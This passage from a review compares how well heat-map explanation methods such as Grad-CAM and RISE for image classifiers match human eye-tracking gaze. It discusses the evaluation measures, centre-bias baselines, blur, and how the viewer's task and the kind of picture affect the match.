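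To address this, they divided each picture into 16 blocks and checked only whether the average fixation and the Grad-CAM peak fell in the same block, which would happen by chance 6.25 per cent of the time. This reduces the gaze data to Grad-CAM's resolution. However, it treats the networks slightly unequally, because Grad-CAM maps with four columns of cells fit the blocks exactly, while those with seven don't.

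Blur has a larger effect than one might expect. Take a heat map and a gaze map that each contain a single Gaussian patch, with widths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and centres a distance $d$ apart. If the picture is large compared with the patches, Pearson's correlation is approximately

$$r\approx\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\Big)$$

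Two patches centered on the same point correlate at only 0.80 if one is 15 pixels wide and the other 30. Patches centered 30 pixels apart correlate at 0.37 if both are 15 pixels wide and at 0.78 if both are 30. Blurring both maps more can therefore double the score even if the classifier and the places people looked stay the same.

The ideal amount of blur also depends on the measure. In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) worked out which map would score best on each measure if the true probability of a fixation at every pixel were known. For NSS, it is the probability map itself. For Kullback-Leibler divergence, and very nearly for Pearson's correlation, it is that map blurred by the same amount as the gaze map. Grad-CAM's soft outlines may therefore raise its correlation with a blurred gaze map.

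Tuning the blur can reduce this advantage. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, compared gaze with the internal attention of models that write captions. They blurred the maps from three older gaze-prediction methods, using the best width for each, and checked that their own models ranked in the same order when each had its best blur. When tuning the blur for heat maps, choosing the width on separate pictures keeps the tuning itself from raising the scores.

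### How the measures rank the same maps

Research on predicting fixations offers much more evidence about the measures than the few studies of heat maps do. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* ranked the models in the MIT benchmark by each of eight measures. The rankings by Pearson's correlation, NSS, AUC and two others agreed well, with rank correlations from 0.76 to 0.98. Kullback-Leibler divergence ranked the models differently because it is sensitive to zeros. Shuffled AUC, which takes its comparison points from fixations on other pictures and so gives no credit for centre bias, also produced a different ranking.

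Kümmerer and colleagues tested six models on 1,003 photographs, each viewed by 15 people, and found that the ranking of the models' original maps depended on the measure. They then converted each model's output to a probability map and derived a separate map from it for each measure. With these new maps, all seven measures gave the same ranking. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) had already found that converting the maps to probabilities removed much of the disagreement.

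This conversion is unsuitable for explanations because it adjusts the brightness scale to recorded gaze and adds a centre bias. Those changes are reasonable for a model meant to predict gaze, but a Grad-CAM or RISE map altered in this way would no longer show only what the method computed from the classifier. Studies of heat maps are better off reporting several measures on the unaltered maps, and a difference between two methods is more convincing when it appears on every measure.

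### Reference points

A correlation of 0.4 means little unless we know what simpler maps would score. The following averages from *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* are for 300 photographs, each seen by 39 people for two seconds:

| Map compared with gaze | Pearson | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC | Kullback-Leibler (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.09 |
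| Gaze on another picture | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 6.12 |
| Bright patch in the centre | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| One other viewer | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 6.19 |
| Unlimited other viewers (estimated) | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0 |

The uniform map provides the no-information baseline, which is 0 for correlation but far from 0 for cosine similarity. The centre patch is a much harder baseline to beat. Its AUC is within 0.02 of the AUC for another person's gaze, although the patch is the same for every photograph.

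The centre patch can beat trained models. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, used webcams to record 2,993 American adults looking at news images. The centre patch had an AUC of 0.715, and the best of six gaze-prediction models had 0.692. On shuffled AUC, the centre patch fell to 0.502 and all six models beat it, the best with 0.543. Switching to shuffled AUC also changed the order of the four deep networks, moving UNISAL from last to first and DeepGazeIIE from first to last.

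If the horse is in the middle of the photograph and the classifier relies on it, a correct heat map is bright in the middle, and shuffled AUC lowers its score for that. Another option is to subtract a centre map's score from the ordinary score. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) does this for models that produce sequences of fixations, after scaling every score so that a human sequence gets 1 and a sequence that stays in a corner gets 0. A negative result means that a model scored lower than one that always predicts the centre.

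Comparing a heat map with an evenly filled outline of the object shows whether the map matches gaze beyond locating the object. If the object in the four-cell picture covers the first two cells, its filled outline is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which correlates with gaze at 0.88. Map A scores higher, at 0.99, but most of that score comes from simply being on the object. A heat map that scores below the outline is a worse guide to where people looked than the object's position and shape alone.

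The last reference point is how well viewers agree with one another, which limits what any heat map can achieve. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) computes it for each picture as the average Pearson correlation between pairs of viewers. This helps to show whether a model improved on all pictures or only on those with one obvious thing to look at. It also expresses each improvement as a share of the room that was left:

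$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{1-r_{\text{old}}}$$

The formula divides the rise in correlation by the gap between the starting value and 1, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as 0.25 and a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 as 0.67. This assumes that a correlation of 1 is attainable, but disagreement between viewers and noise in their gaze data may make that impossible.

Agreement between individual viewers is too low a ceiling for a model's score. In Christian and colleagues' study, the maps of two viewers had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.272 when viewers had to say what a person in the picture was paying attention to, and 0.248 when they described the whole scene. The researchers report each model's score as a percentage of these values. But each viewer's map is noisy because it is based on few fixations, and a comparison of two viewers includes the noise from both maps.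 If a viewer's map consists of a shared pattern plus independent noise, and two viewers correlate at 0.27, the shared pattern alone would correlate with each of them at about $\sqrt{0.27}$, or 0.52. The best captioning model reached 89 per cent of the reported ceiling, but its score might be less than half of what is possible.

When a heat map is compared with the pooled gaze of many people, the fairer upper limit for its score is how well one group's pooled map matches another's. Sirotkina used a map built from some viewers to predict where other viewers of the same image looked. That map reached an AUC of 0.735, only 0.02 above the centre map, so any heat map had very little room to beat the centre map on those images.

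## Which matches human gaze better on everyday photographs, Grad-CAM or RISE?

RISE has matched gaze better than Grad-CAM in most of the four studies that compare them directly, but the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Two of the studies use the same viewers, and a third tests only a vision transformer, a type of network that Grad-CAM handles badly. In the fourth, Grad-CAM did better on two of three measures. For convolutional networks such as ResNet50, which method matches gaze better has so far depended on the measure.

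### Five viewers, three measures

Muddamsetty and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and RISE while testing a method of their own, SIDU (similarity difference and uniqueness). Five people viewed 100 ImageNet photographs from ten classes for three seconds each and had to identify the object. The researchers pooled the viewers' fixations into one gaze map per photograph.

SIDU turns each feature map of the last convolutional layer into a mask and runs the network on the picture under each mask, much as Score-CAM does. A mask gets a large weight if the network's output under it is close to the output for the unmasked picture and differs from the outputs under the other masks. Muddamsetty and colleagues designed SIDU to highlight whole objects because they thought Grad-CAM and RISE often mark only part of an object.

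| Method | Correlation | AUC | Kullback-Leibler (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.271 | 0.683 | 9.79 |
| RISE | 0.197 | 0.639 | 8.44 |
| SIDU | 0.331 | 0.771 | 4.30 |

SIDU came first on every measure. Grad-CAM beat RISE on correlation and AUC, and RISE beat Grad-CAM on divergence.

On faithfulness, the order was clearer. Muddamsetty and colleagues ran the insertion and deletion tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and RISE did better than Grad-CAM each time:

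| Method | ResNet50, insertion | ResNet50, deletion | VGG16, insertion | VGG16, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.629 | 0.154 | 0.417 | 0.155 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.135 | 0.471 | 0.131 |

The gap in insertion on ResNet50 is tiny, and these tests resemble RISE's own procedure, so they may favour it.

Muddamsetty and colleagues don't report how much the gaze scores varied between photographs. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports a standard deviation that can serve as a rough guide. Across 284 photographs, Grad-CAM's correlation with gaze for VGG16 averaged 0.397, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If the scores of Muddamsetty and colleagues varied as much, each of their averages over 100 photographs would have a standard error of about 0.03. The difference of 0.074 between Grad-CAM and RISE would then be nearly twice its own standard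 error, assuming the two sets of scores were unrelated. Both methods explained the same photographs, which usually makes such a difference more precise. Chance in the selection of photographs therefore probably doesn't explain Grad-CAM's lead, but the lead could easily be smaller in a larger sample.

Grad-CAM's lead also depended on clean pictures. Muddamsetty and colleagues repeated the comparison after adding adversarial noise, small changes computed from the network's gradients that cause the network to misclassify a picture but are hard for people to see. In one example, ResNet50 labelled a flamingo "American egret" and then, with more noise, "nematode". At the highest noise level, Grad-CAM's AUC fell to 0.628, below RISE's 0.646, and its correlation fell to 0.211, almost level with RISE's 0.207.

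RISE's scores hardly changed at any noise level. One possible reason is that random masks break up the noise, so the network identifies the right class in many of the masked copies. Another is that RISE's modest match with gaze depends little on whether the network recognises the object.

### Naming and explaining

Qi and colleagues collected much more gaze data. Their 62 viewers saw 160 photographs from 20 categories, such as lion, lemon, harp and sofa, and did two tasks with each. In the classification task, they named the category aloud as soon as they recognised it, which took about a second. In the explanation task, they saw the photograph again with the correct label and typed an explanation of why the label applied, as if to someone who did not know the category, such as a very young child. The sample answer, for an elephant, described the trunk, a tusk and a big triangular ear.

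Just before each photograph appeared, the viewer had to look at a cross in the upper left corner of the screen, so the viewer chose where to make the first fixation on the photograph.

The researchers then grouped the viewers by how they moved their eyes. For each viewer and photograph, they fitted a hidden Markov model, which describes a series of fixations as moves between a few elliptical regions where fixations are likely. The model also includes the probability of moving from any region to any other. The fitting procedure chose the number of regions, up to ten. A clustering algorithm then divided the viewers into two groups whose members had similar models across all the photographs. Unlike a gaze map, this analysis takes the order of fixations into account.

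In both tasks, one group was focused, with small regions on part of the object, and the other was explorative, with larger regions. Each viewer also received a score between the two patterns. In a slightly different notation from the paper's, it is

$$\mathrm{EF}=\frac{L_E-L_F}{|L_E|+|L_F|}$$

where $L_E$ and $L_F$ are the logarithms of how probable the viewer's fixations are under the explorative and the focused group's models. A higher score means a more explorative viewer.

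Focused viewers named objects faster than explorative viewers, in 945 milliseconds on average compared with 1,015. In their explanations, explorative viewers wrote more about what could be seen, and two computer-vision experts rated these explanations as more useful for teaching a beginner, at 4.4 out of 7 compared with 3.7. But people who read the explanations without seeing the photographs correctly guessed the category from only 53 per cent of the explorative viewers' texts, compared with 63 per cent of the focused viewers'. The focused viewers relied more on related concepts, which help a reader who already knows the category.

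A viewer's strategy in one task did not predict their strategy in the other. People generally explored more when explaining than when naming.

### RISE ahead on both measures

Qi and colleagues made four gaze maps of each photograph, one for each combination of task and group. They compared these with ResNet50 heat maps from Grad-CAM, RISE and PCB-RISE, the version of RISE that corrects for uneven coverage. PCB-RISE was closest to gaze, RISE came second and Grad-CAM last. The order was the same for all four gaze maps and for both measures, cosine similarity and Kullback-Leibler divergence.

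All three methods matched gaze better during explanation than during naming, and they matched the explorative viewers best. Qi and colleagues suggest that a heat map marks everything that contributed to the classifier's answer, and that people who are explaining likewise look at everything relevant. Someone who only has to name the object can stop after seeing enough to recognise it. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues report that gaze recorded during explanation was a more faithful guide to what image classifiers used than gaze recorded during classification.

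Differences in the amount of gaze data could explain part of this pattern more simply. People can make only a few fixations in one second of viewing, whereas typing an explanation takes much longer and allows more. Within the explanation task, the explorative group had more members than the focused group (47 versus 15), and they made more fixations each. A map that pools more fixations is smoother and less noisy, which tends to make it more similar to any broad heat map. Building all four gaze maps from equal numbers of fixations would show how much of the difference remains.

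As a control, Qi and colleagues compared the gaze maps of explorative viewers during explanation with evenly filled outlines of the objects. On both measures, the outlines matched gaze better than Grad-CAM did, about as well as RISE, and less well than PCB-RISE.

The paper shows the average similarities as charts, but its test statistics indicate the size of the differences. Dividing each statistic by the square root of the number of photographs gives the average difference in standard deviations of the differences across photographs. On cosine similarity, the outlines led Grad-CAM by 1.05 standard deviations, and PCB-RISE led the outlines by 0.45. On divergence, the leads were 0.75 and 0.57. Grad-CAM's shortfall against the outlines is therefore large, and PCB-RISE's advantage over them is moderate.

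PCB-RISE matches gaze better than an evenly filled outline of the object does, so Qi and colleagues infer that its match cannot be fully explained by its heat maps lying on the object. But gaze maps fade outwards from the places people look at most. A blurred outline, brightest in the middle of the object, might match gaze as well as PCB-RISE without any information from the classifier.

PCB-RISE's lead over ordinary RISE is also surprising, because with thousands of masks the correction should change most maps only slightly. But a slight change can still produce a consistent difference across 160 photographs.

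### Gaze maps from a network

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, had already ranked RISE above Grad-CAM with a different measure. They first ran a pilot study to test whether free viewing would give a suitable standard for explanations. Twenty people looked freely at the same 160 photographs for five seconds each and explained the labels in a later session.

People's gaze was more focused when they explained the labels than during free viewing, when they looked more often at things unrelated to the labelled object. Yang and colleagues concluded that explanation gaze was the better standard. However, the free-viewing session always came first, so people already knew the photographs when they explained them, and that may also have made their gaze more focused.

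The researchers then recruited 42 more people for the explanation task, bringing the total to 62. They built the gaze maps only from the explorative viewers' fixations, because experts had tended to rate the explanations of more explorative viewers higher (a correlation of 0.48).

Since eye tracking is slow, they trained a network to predict such maps from a photograph and its label. They trained it first on SALICON, a large collection of free-viewing data, and then on the 160 photographs. On photographs held back from this second stage, the correlation between predicted and real maps was 0.88, compared with 0.73 after training on SALICON alone.

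Yang and colleagues used this network to predict gaze for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and compared the predictions with heat maps from ResNet50. The mean absolute error was 0.44 for RISE, 0.70 for Grad-CAM and 0.89 for guided backpropagation.

A network predicted the gaze maps for these 1,000 photographs without data from human viewers, so any bias in the network affects the result. Yang and colleagues observe that the predicted maps tend to concentrate on the middle of the picture, whereas Grad-CAM and RISE also highlight areas away from the centre.

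The errors are strangely large. If both maps run from 0 to 1, a black heat map has an error equal to the average brightness of the gaze map. That average is about 0.06 for one Gaussian spot 21 pixels wide in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and 0.28 for five separate spots. An error of 0.70 would require the two maps to be nearly opposite over most of the picture. Yang and colleagues do not state how they scaled the maps for this comparison. Unless the scaling was unusual, Grad-CAM's compact bright patches seem unlikely to produce such a large error.

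This study adds less to Qi and colleagues' result than a separate experiment would. Qi and colleagues acknowledge using some of the same data, and both papers' explanation tasks have the same 62 viewers and 160 photographs. Both papers use a ResNet50 from the same software library. The 1,000 ImageNet photographs test the heat maps on new pictures, but the standard of comparison still comes from one group of people at one university.

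### Gaze and a vision transformer

The most recent of the four comparisons is in *FovEx* (Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, also called FovEx, imitates human vision, which is sharp in only a small area. It blurs the picture, sharpens one round area, and uses gradients to move that area to where it most helps the classifier. After repeating this several times, it adds up round patches at the chosen places to make a heat map.

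Panda and colleagues compared FovEx, RISE and Grad-CAM with human gaze on MIT1003, a collection of 1,003 photographs that people had viewed freely. The classifier was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They ran the insertion and deletion tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly.

| Method | NSS | AUC | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
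| FovEx | 0.716 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.240 |
| RISE | 0.629 | 0.640 | 0.782 | 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.558 | 0.818 | 0.157 |

RISE matched gaze far better than Grad-CAM on both NSS and AUC. Neither score changes when the whole background of a map becomes brighter, so RISE's raised background cannot be the reason for its better match.

Grad-CAM's poor match with human gaze is probably due to the type of network. Panda and colleagues point to several features of vision transformers that interfere with Grad-CAM, including unstable gradients and attention between distant patches. They also cite evidence that these networks store information for internal calculations in unimportant background patches, which can appear as stray bright spots in the heat maps. Grad-CAM++ did even worse than Grad-CAM, with an NSS of 0.037, which is close to no match.

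But Grad-CAM's maps were not clearly less faithful. Its deletion score was level with RISE's, and its insertion score was better. RISE did much better on a third test, which shows the network only what the map highlights. The network's confidence fell by an average of 15.7 per cent with RISE and 40.1 per cent with Grad-CAM.

Panda and colleagues also tested the faithfulness of both methods on ResNet50, where their insertion scores were almost equal (0.372 for RISE and 0.368 for Grad-CAM). They did not compare the ResNet50 maps with gaze, so their study does not show which method matches gaze better on a convolutional network. The newer study by Stefani and colleagues does not show this either, because it tests only Grad-CAM and two close relatives on convolutional networks.

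### The measures disagree along one line

Sorting the results by measure reveals a pattern:

| Network | Measure | Depends on background level | Study | Closer to gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Cosine similarity | yes | Qi and colleagues | RISE |
| ResNet50 | Kullback-Leibler divergence | yes | Qi and colleagues | RISE |
| ResNet50 | Mean absolute error | yes | Yang and colleagues | RISE |
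| Convolutional | Kullback-Leibler divergence | yes | Muddamsetty and colleagues | RISE |
| Convolutional | Correlation | no | Muddamsetty and colleagues | Grad-CAM |
| Convolutional | AUC | no | Muddamsetty and colleagues | Grad-CAM |
| ViT-B/16 | NSS and AUC | no | Panda and colleagues | RISE |

On convolutional networks, RISE did better on every measure that depends on the background level, and Grad-CAM did better on both measures that do not. The findings of Qi and colleagues and those of Muddamsetty and colleagues may therefore only appear to conflict.

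A short calculation shows how the same maps could give both results. Let $v_H$ be the standard deviation of a heat map's values divided by their average, and let $v_G$ be the same ratio for the gaze map. If $r$ is Pearson's correlation between the maps, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(H,G)=\frac{1+r\,v_H\,v_G}{\sqrt{(1+v_H^2)(1+v_G^2)}}$$

A Grad-CAM map has a bright patch on a black background, so its values vary a lot relative to their average and $v_H$ is high. A RISE map has a raised background, so $v_H$ is low. If the ratio is 1.5 for Grad-CAM, 0.5 for RISE and 1.5 for the gaze map, the correlations from Muddamsetty and colleagues (0.271 for Grad-CAM and 0.197 for RISE) give cosine similarities of 0.50 for Grad-CAM and 0.57 for RISE. A uniform map, which contains no information, would get 0.55.

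The method with the better correlation thus gets the worse cosine similarity. With these ratios, Grad-CAM would need a correlation of about 0.38 to match RISE at 0.197. The ratios are only plausible guesses, but they show that Qi and colleagues' ranking on cosine similarity does not imply that RISE's bright areas lie closer to where people looked. Computing Pearson's correlation or NSS on their existing maps would show whether they do.

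Rankings of other methods also change with the measure. In *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grad-CAM correlated more strongly with gaze than FEM, another method that uses the last feature maps (0.397 compared with 0.356), but FEM scored higher on a measure of overlap (0.600 compared with 0.586). In Panda and colleagues' study, RISE had a much higher NSS than GAE, a method that combines gradients with a transformer's attention, but a lower AUC.

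Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, studied this dependence systematically, using object and lesion masks instead of gaze. They varied the form of the reference map, the measure, and whether they first applied a threshold to the heat maps. These choices changed the results, and their effects differed between types of heat map. They conclude that agreement with a reference is not a fixed property of an explanation method.

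### Zeros and missing parts

Zeros in the Grad-CAM maps could explain Grad-CAM's high divergence in Muddamsetty and colleagues' study, but they can't explain RISE's divergence of 8.44. A uniform heat map has a divergence of about 2.0 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a gaze map with one Gaussian spot 20 pixels wide. For RISE to reach 8.44, the geometric mean of its map's brightness where people looked would have to be less than 1/500 of the map's average brightness. But RISE's background is normally well above zero, and its AUC of 0.639 means that the places where people looked were usually brighter than the rest.

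Swapping the two maps in the formula could produce such high values, because gaze maps are almost zero over large areas. But RISE maps spread more widely than Grad-CAM maps, so the swap should have made RISE score worse than Grad-CAM, and it scored better. Another processing step, such as rounding or a threshold, may have put zeros into the RISE maps as well. Either way, the divergence scores in this study are poor evidence that RISE matches gaze better.

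*Performance evaluation of Explainable AI methods against adversarial noise*, by Fenoy and Ciontos, strengthens that suspicion. It compared Grad-CAM and SIDU with gaze. Fenoy and Ciontos also co-wrote the SIDU paper, and the two studies share a design, with five viewers, 100 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and three seconds of viewing.

| Paper | Method | Kullback-Leibler (lower is better) | Correlation |
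|---|---|---|---|
| Fenoy and Ciontos | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Fenoy and Ciontos | SIDU | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Muddamsetty and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 9.79 | 0.271 |
| Muddamsetty and colleagues | SIDU | 4.30 | 0.331 |

Grad-CAM's divergence is twelve times as high in one paper as in the other, and the two methods rank in the opposite order on both measures. Some of the example photographs are the same, so the gaze recordings may be too. A different classifier could explain part of the twelvefold difference, but a gap that large suggests that the researchers prepared the maps differently. The smallest amount of adversarial noise lowered Grad-CAM's correlation with gaze from 0.20 to −0.11 in Fenoy and Ciontos' paper, but only from 0.271 to 0.253 in the SIDU paper.

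Zeros alone cannot explain Grad-CAM's last place in Qi and colleagues' study either. The object outlines are also zero everywhere outside the object, but they did better than Grad-CAM on both measures. In the formula above, an outline that covers 30 per cent of a picture has a ratio of about 1.5, the value assumed for Grad-CAM. If the two kinds of map have similar ratios, the outlines' higher cosine similarity means they also correlated better with gaze.

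This suggests that Grad-CAM's bright patches missed parts of the object that people looked at. Other results fit that explanation. The maps that ranked first in the comparisons, from SIDU and FovEx, tend to cover the whole object, and explorative viewers spread their gaze over more of it. But the inventors of SIDU and FovEx ran those tests, and neither study included an outline as a control.

### Blur, task and number of viewers

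On ResNet50, Grad-CAM and RISE both start from a 7 by 7 grid, but RISE blurs more. Interpolation turns a single active cell of a Grad-CAM map into a spot with a standard deviation of about 13 pixels. If the classifier's answer depended on a single point, RISE would show a spot around it with a standard deviation of about 21 pixels, because interpolation affects both which masks reveal the point and how each mask spreads its weight over neighbouring pixels.

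Blur alone can put either method ahead, depending on how wide the gaze spots are. When all spots are centred on the same place, a 21-pixel gaze spot correlates at 1.00 with the RISE spot and 0.90 with the Grad-CAM spot. A 10-pixel gaze spot correlates at 0.78 with the RISE spot and 0.97 with the Grad-CAM spot.

Qi and colleagues give their blur as 21 pixels, or half a degree of visual angle. The two figures agree for the photographs as displayed, in a frame of 400 by 520 pixels, but the researchers shrank the pictures to 217 by 217 pixels before making the maps. At that size, half a degree is only about 10 pixels and 21 pixels is about one degree, and Qi and colleagues do not make clear which applies. Gaze maps also combine many fixations, so their bright areas are wider than a single spot, which probably gives RISE some advantage. Muddamsetty and colleagues do not state the width of their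 blur, so blur could account for part of the difference between the studies.

The viewers' task is a less likely cause of the disagreement. Muddamsetty and colleagues asked people to identify objects, which is similar to Qi and colleagues' classification task, yet the two studies rank Grad-CAM and RISE differently. Within Qi and colleagues' study, the task changed the size of the gap between methods but not their order. However, the two studies used different viewing times, three seconds in one and about one second in the other.

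Muddamsetty and colleagues had only five viewers, so their gaze maps contain perhaps 50 fixations per photograph. Such noisy maps lower the scores of all methods and can change how the methods rank on a single photograph, but most of that noise should cancel out over 100 photographs. A more serious problem is that few or none of the five viewers may have used one of the two strategies that Qi and colleagues found. If most were focused viewers, the gaze maps would be more compact, which might suit Grad-CAM better. In Qi and colleagues' data, though, RISE also matched the gaze of focused viewers better than Grad-CAM did, at least on their two measures.

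### Do people look at causes?

Qi and colleagues suggest that RISE resembles human gaze because it selects the features that visibly make a difference. In their account, people prefer to explain things by causes that others can observe. RISE works similarly, by hiding parts of the picture and recording how the answer changes, while Grad-CAM uses derivatives inside the network, which nobody can see in the picture.

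They listed this result among their hypotheses, but Yang and colleagues had already published the same ranking with the same viewers, so the prediction counts for less than it normally would.

The explanation also fits poorly with Qi and colleagues' own results. RISE was closer to gaze than Grad-CAM in the classification task too, where people only had to name the object, not explain anything. The object outlines, which contain no information about causes or the classifier, matched gaze about as well as RISE did, so a map can reach RISE's level just by covering the object.

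The methods also differ less sharply than the explanation requires. Grad-CAM's derivatives are causal too, because they measure how a small change in an activation affects the class score. RISE differs by making large changes to the picture itself and by starting from the probability instead of the logit. Any of these differences could affect the match with gaze, and so could RISE's wider blur and brighter background. Testing only one method from each family can't separate these effects, and Qi and colleagues say it is unclear how other methods, such as LIME, would compare.

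Panda and colleagues tested more methods, but only with free viewing and a vision transformer. One was Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the mask that most affects the output. Its NSS of 0.620 was close to RISE's 0.629 and well above the 0.412 for GAE, which uses gradients. These scores fit the idea that methods match gaze better when they observe how changes to the image affect the output. On AUC, however, GAE scored 0.688, ahead of Meaningful Perturbation at 0.670 and RISE at 0.640.

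A better test would control for the other differences. Researchers could compute RISE from the logit and Grad-CAM from the probability, give both maps the same blur and background, and compare them with the same gaze maps. The causal account would be supported if RISE still matched explanation gaze better, but led by a smaller margin for gaze during naming.

### No comparison with the centre

None of the four studies checks whether either method matches gaze better than a bright patch in the middle of the picture. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023) uses such a patch as a baseline when comparing Grad-CAM and other methods, but not RISE, with attention maps for 50 SALICON photographs. Its stated reason is that objects in popular classification datasets are usually in the centre.

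The available scores suggest that both methods would have trouble beating a centre patch. On the 300 photographs of the MIT benchmark, the patch had an NSS of 0.92 and an AUC of 0.78. In Panda and colleagues' study of similar free viewing, RISE reached only 0.629 and 0.640, and even FovEx scored lower than the patch on both measures. Muddamsetty and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.683 for Grad-CAM and 0.639 for RISE, no better than the 0.68 obtained in the MIT data by using people's gaze on a different photograph as the prediction. Scores from different collections are only roughly comparable, because the photographs, viewing times and numbers of viewers differ. Still, the centre patch's lead over Grad-CAM is 0.10 in AUC, more than twice Grad-CAM's 0.04 lead over RISE.

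## How much does the match depend on the viewer's task and the kind of picture?

Most photographs in the direct comparisons of Grad-CAM and RISE show one labelled object, such as a lion or a harp. The brightest areas of heat maps and gaze maps coincide much more often on pictures like these than on pictures without a main object. The viewer's instructions make little difference to the match when the task is to recognise the picture, but they can make a large difference when people are looking for different things.

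### Three tasks and three kinds of picture

Müller and colleagues varied both the viewer's task and the kind of picture in one experiment. They chose 60 photographs from Places365, a large collection of scenes. Twenty showed a single defining object (a lighthouse or a windmill), 20 were indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and 20 were landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They trained ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet50, to sort scenes into 365 classes. They made the Grad-CAM map for the correct class even when the network predicted a different one.

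Twenty-eight people took part, but the analysis covers 25 because the eye-tracking computer failed to save three recordings. Each person viewed the 60 pictures three times. The first time, they only had to press one of six keys to name the category (spontaneous gaze). The second time, they also had to look deliberately at the areas that mattered most for their decision (gaze-pointing). The third time, they pressed the key and then outlined the relevant area with a mouse (drawing).

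The researchers pooled the data into one human map per picture and task. To calculate Dice overlap, they kept only the brightest 5 per cent of each map, so the score is the share of that area the two maps have in common. Two such areas placed at random would score 0.05 on average. The researchers also computed Pearson's correlation, which they call cross-correlation, between the full maps.

| Human map compared with Grad-CAM | Dice, objects | Dice, indoor | Dice, landscapes | Correlation, objects | Correlation, indoor | Correlation, landscapes |
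|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Gaze-pointing | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The effect of the task on Dice overlap depended on the kind of picture. For objects, the drawings matched Grad-CAM clearly better than either gaze map did. For indoor scenes, pointing and drawing both matched it better than spontaneous gaze did. For landscapes, the differences between tasks were not significant, and the drawings scored 0.06, which is about chance level.

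The maps show some possible reasons for this. When asked to outline the relevant part of a lighthouse picture, nearly everyone outlined the lighthouse, but they also looked at nearby boats. Outlines of deserts varied greatly, since some people outlined all the sand and others only a small patch. In pictures of offices with a person in them, viewers always looked at the person, while Grad-CAM marked a face only once. In landscapes, fixations scattered widely and favoured the centre, while Grad-CAM usually marked one area and showed no sign of centre bias.

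Grad-CAM made mistakes on object pictures. It marked a car in a photograph of a lighthouse in a town, and it missed a lighthouse in the snow. It also tended to mark the lower part of lighthouses, whereas people looked at the more distinctive top.

The three picture types are only rough labels. Dining rooms gave results like those for objects, because people and Grad-CAM both concentrated on the table, and offices gave results like those for landscapes. The results seem to depend on whether the evidence for the category is in one place. The experiment used only six categories, and tall buildings were the only object category, so it can't show how far this generalises.

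### Why the two measures disagree

The kind of picture made no significant difference to the match as measured by correlation. Müller and colleagues conclude that correlation and Dice overlap measure different things. Dice overlap compares the places that matter most in each map, and correlation compares how the maps spread over the whole picture.

Two maps can share their brightest area and still correlate weakly. If a heat map and a gaze map each contain one Gaussian patch centred on the lighthouse, and the heat map's patch is six times as wide, the brightest 5 per cent is the same in both, so the Dice overlap is 1. But if both patches are small compared with the picture, the correlation is only about 0.32. The same pattern appeared in the human maps for object pictures, where spontaneous gaze and drawing had a Dice overlap of 0.57 but a correlation of 0.28.

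The opposite happened with the drawings of landscapes, which correlated with Grad-CAM at 0.55 although the brightest areas of the two maps overlapped no more than expected by chance. The combined drawings covered an average of 61 per cent of a landscape, and Grad-CAM gave at least some weight to every part of the picture. Müller and colleagues considered whether such broad maps inflate the correlation. They rejected this as a full explanation because drawings and gaze correlated better on indoor scenes than on objects, even though the drawings of indoor scenes covered four times as much area as the gaze.

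The correlations for objects also varied oddly little across the 20 pictures. For spontaneous gaze, they averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of only 0.06. A single picture with a correlation of zero would have raised the standard deviation to at least 0.07, so the correlation must have stayed above zero even where Grad-CAM missed the lighthouse. Because correlation hardly changes after such a miss, it is a poor guide to whether two maps mark the same place, and the Dice results deserve more weight on that question.

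### When the task changes what people look for

Spontaneous gaze and gaze-pointing produced similar maps, with an average Dice overlap of 0.55 and a correlation of 0.73. People who have to name a scene probably look at its distinctive parts without being asked. They also do so quickly, since maps made from only the first fixation overlapped with Grad-CAM about as much as maps made from all fixations (0.26 and 0.24 for spontaneous gaze). However, people always did the gaze-pointing task second, so they may simply have returned to places they remembered.

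Larger differences between tasks have larger effects on the match. Qi and colleagues found that heat maps matched gaze better when people explained a label than when they named the object. The contrast is even greater between searching and free viewing, as Zhang (2026) found with 2,474 scenes in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*. Each scene had gaze data from ten people who searched for an object, such as a stop sign, and ten who viewed the scene freely for a memory test. Zhang gave matching instructions to Qwen3-VL, a model that processes pictures and text, and asked it to list the places to examine.

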